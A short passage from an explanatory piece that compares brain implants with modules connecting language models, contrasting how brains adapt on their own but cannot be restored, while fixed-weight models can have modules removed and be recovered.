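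Brains may have an advantage because they keep adapting by themselves. Most of these experiments held the language model fixed and trained only the connection, but Fu and colleagues found that training the language model too usually helped more. The rats learned to use their new infrared signal without anyone calculating how their synapses should change.

But changes to a brain are hard to undo. If a module harms a language model whose own weights are fixed, an engineer can remove the module and get the original model back. Flamant and colleagues could try 890 wirings because each one started from the same two models. A surgeon couldn't do this in one patient, because removing an implant doesn't restore the neurons it destroyed or the connections the brain had before adapting to it.
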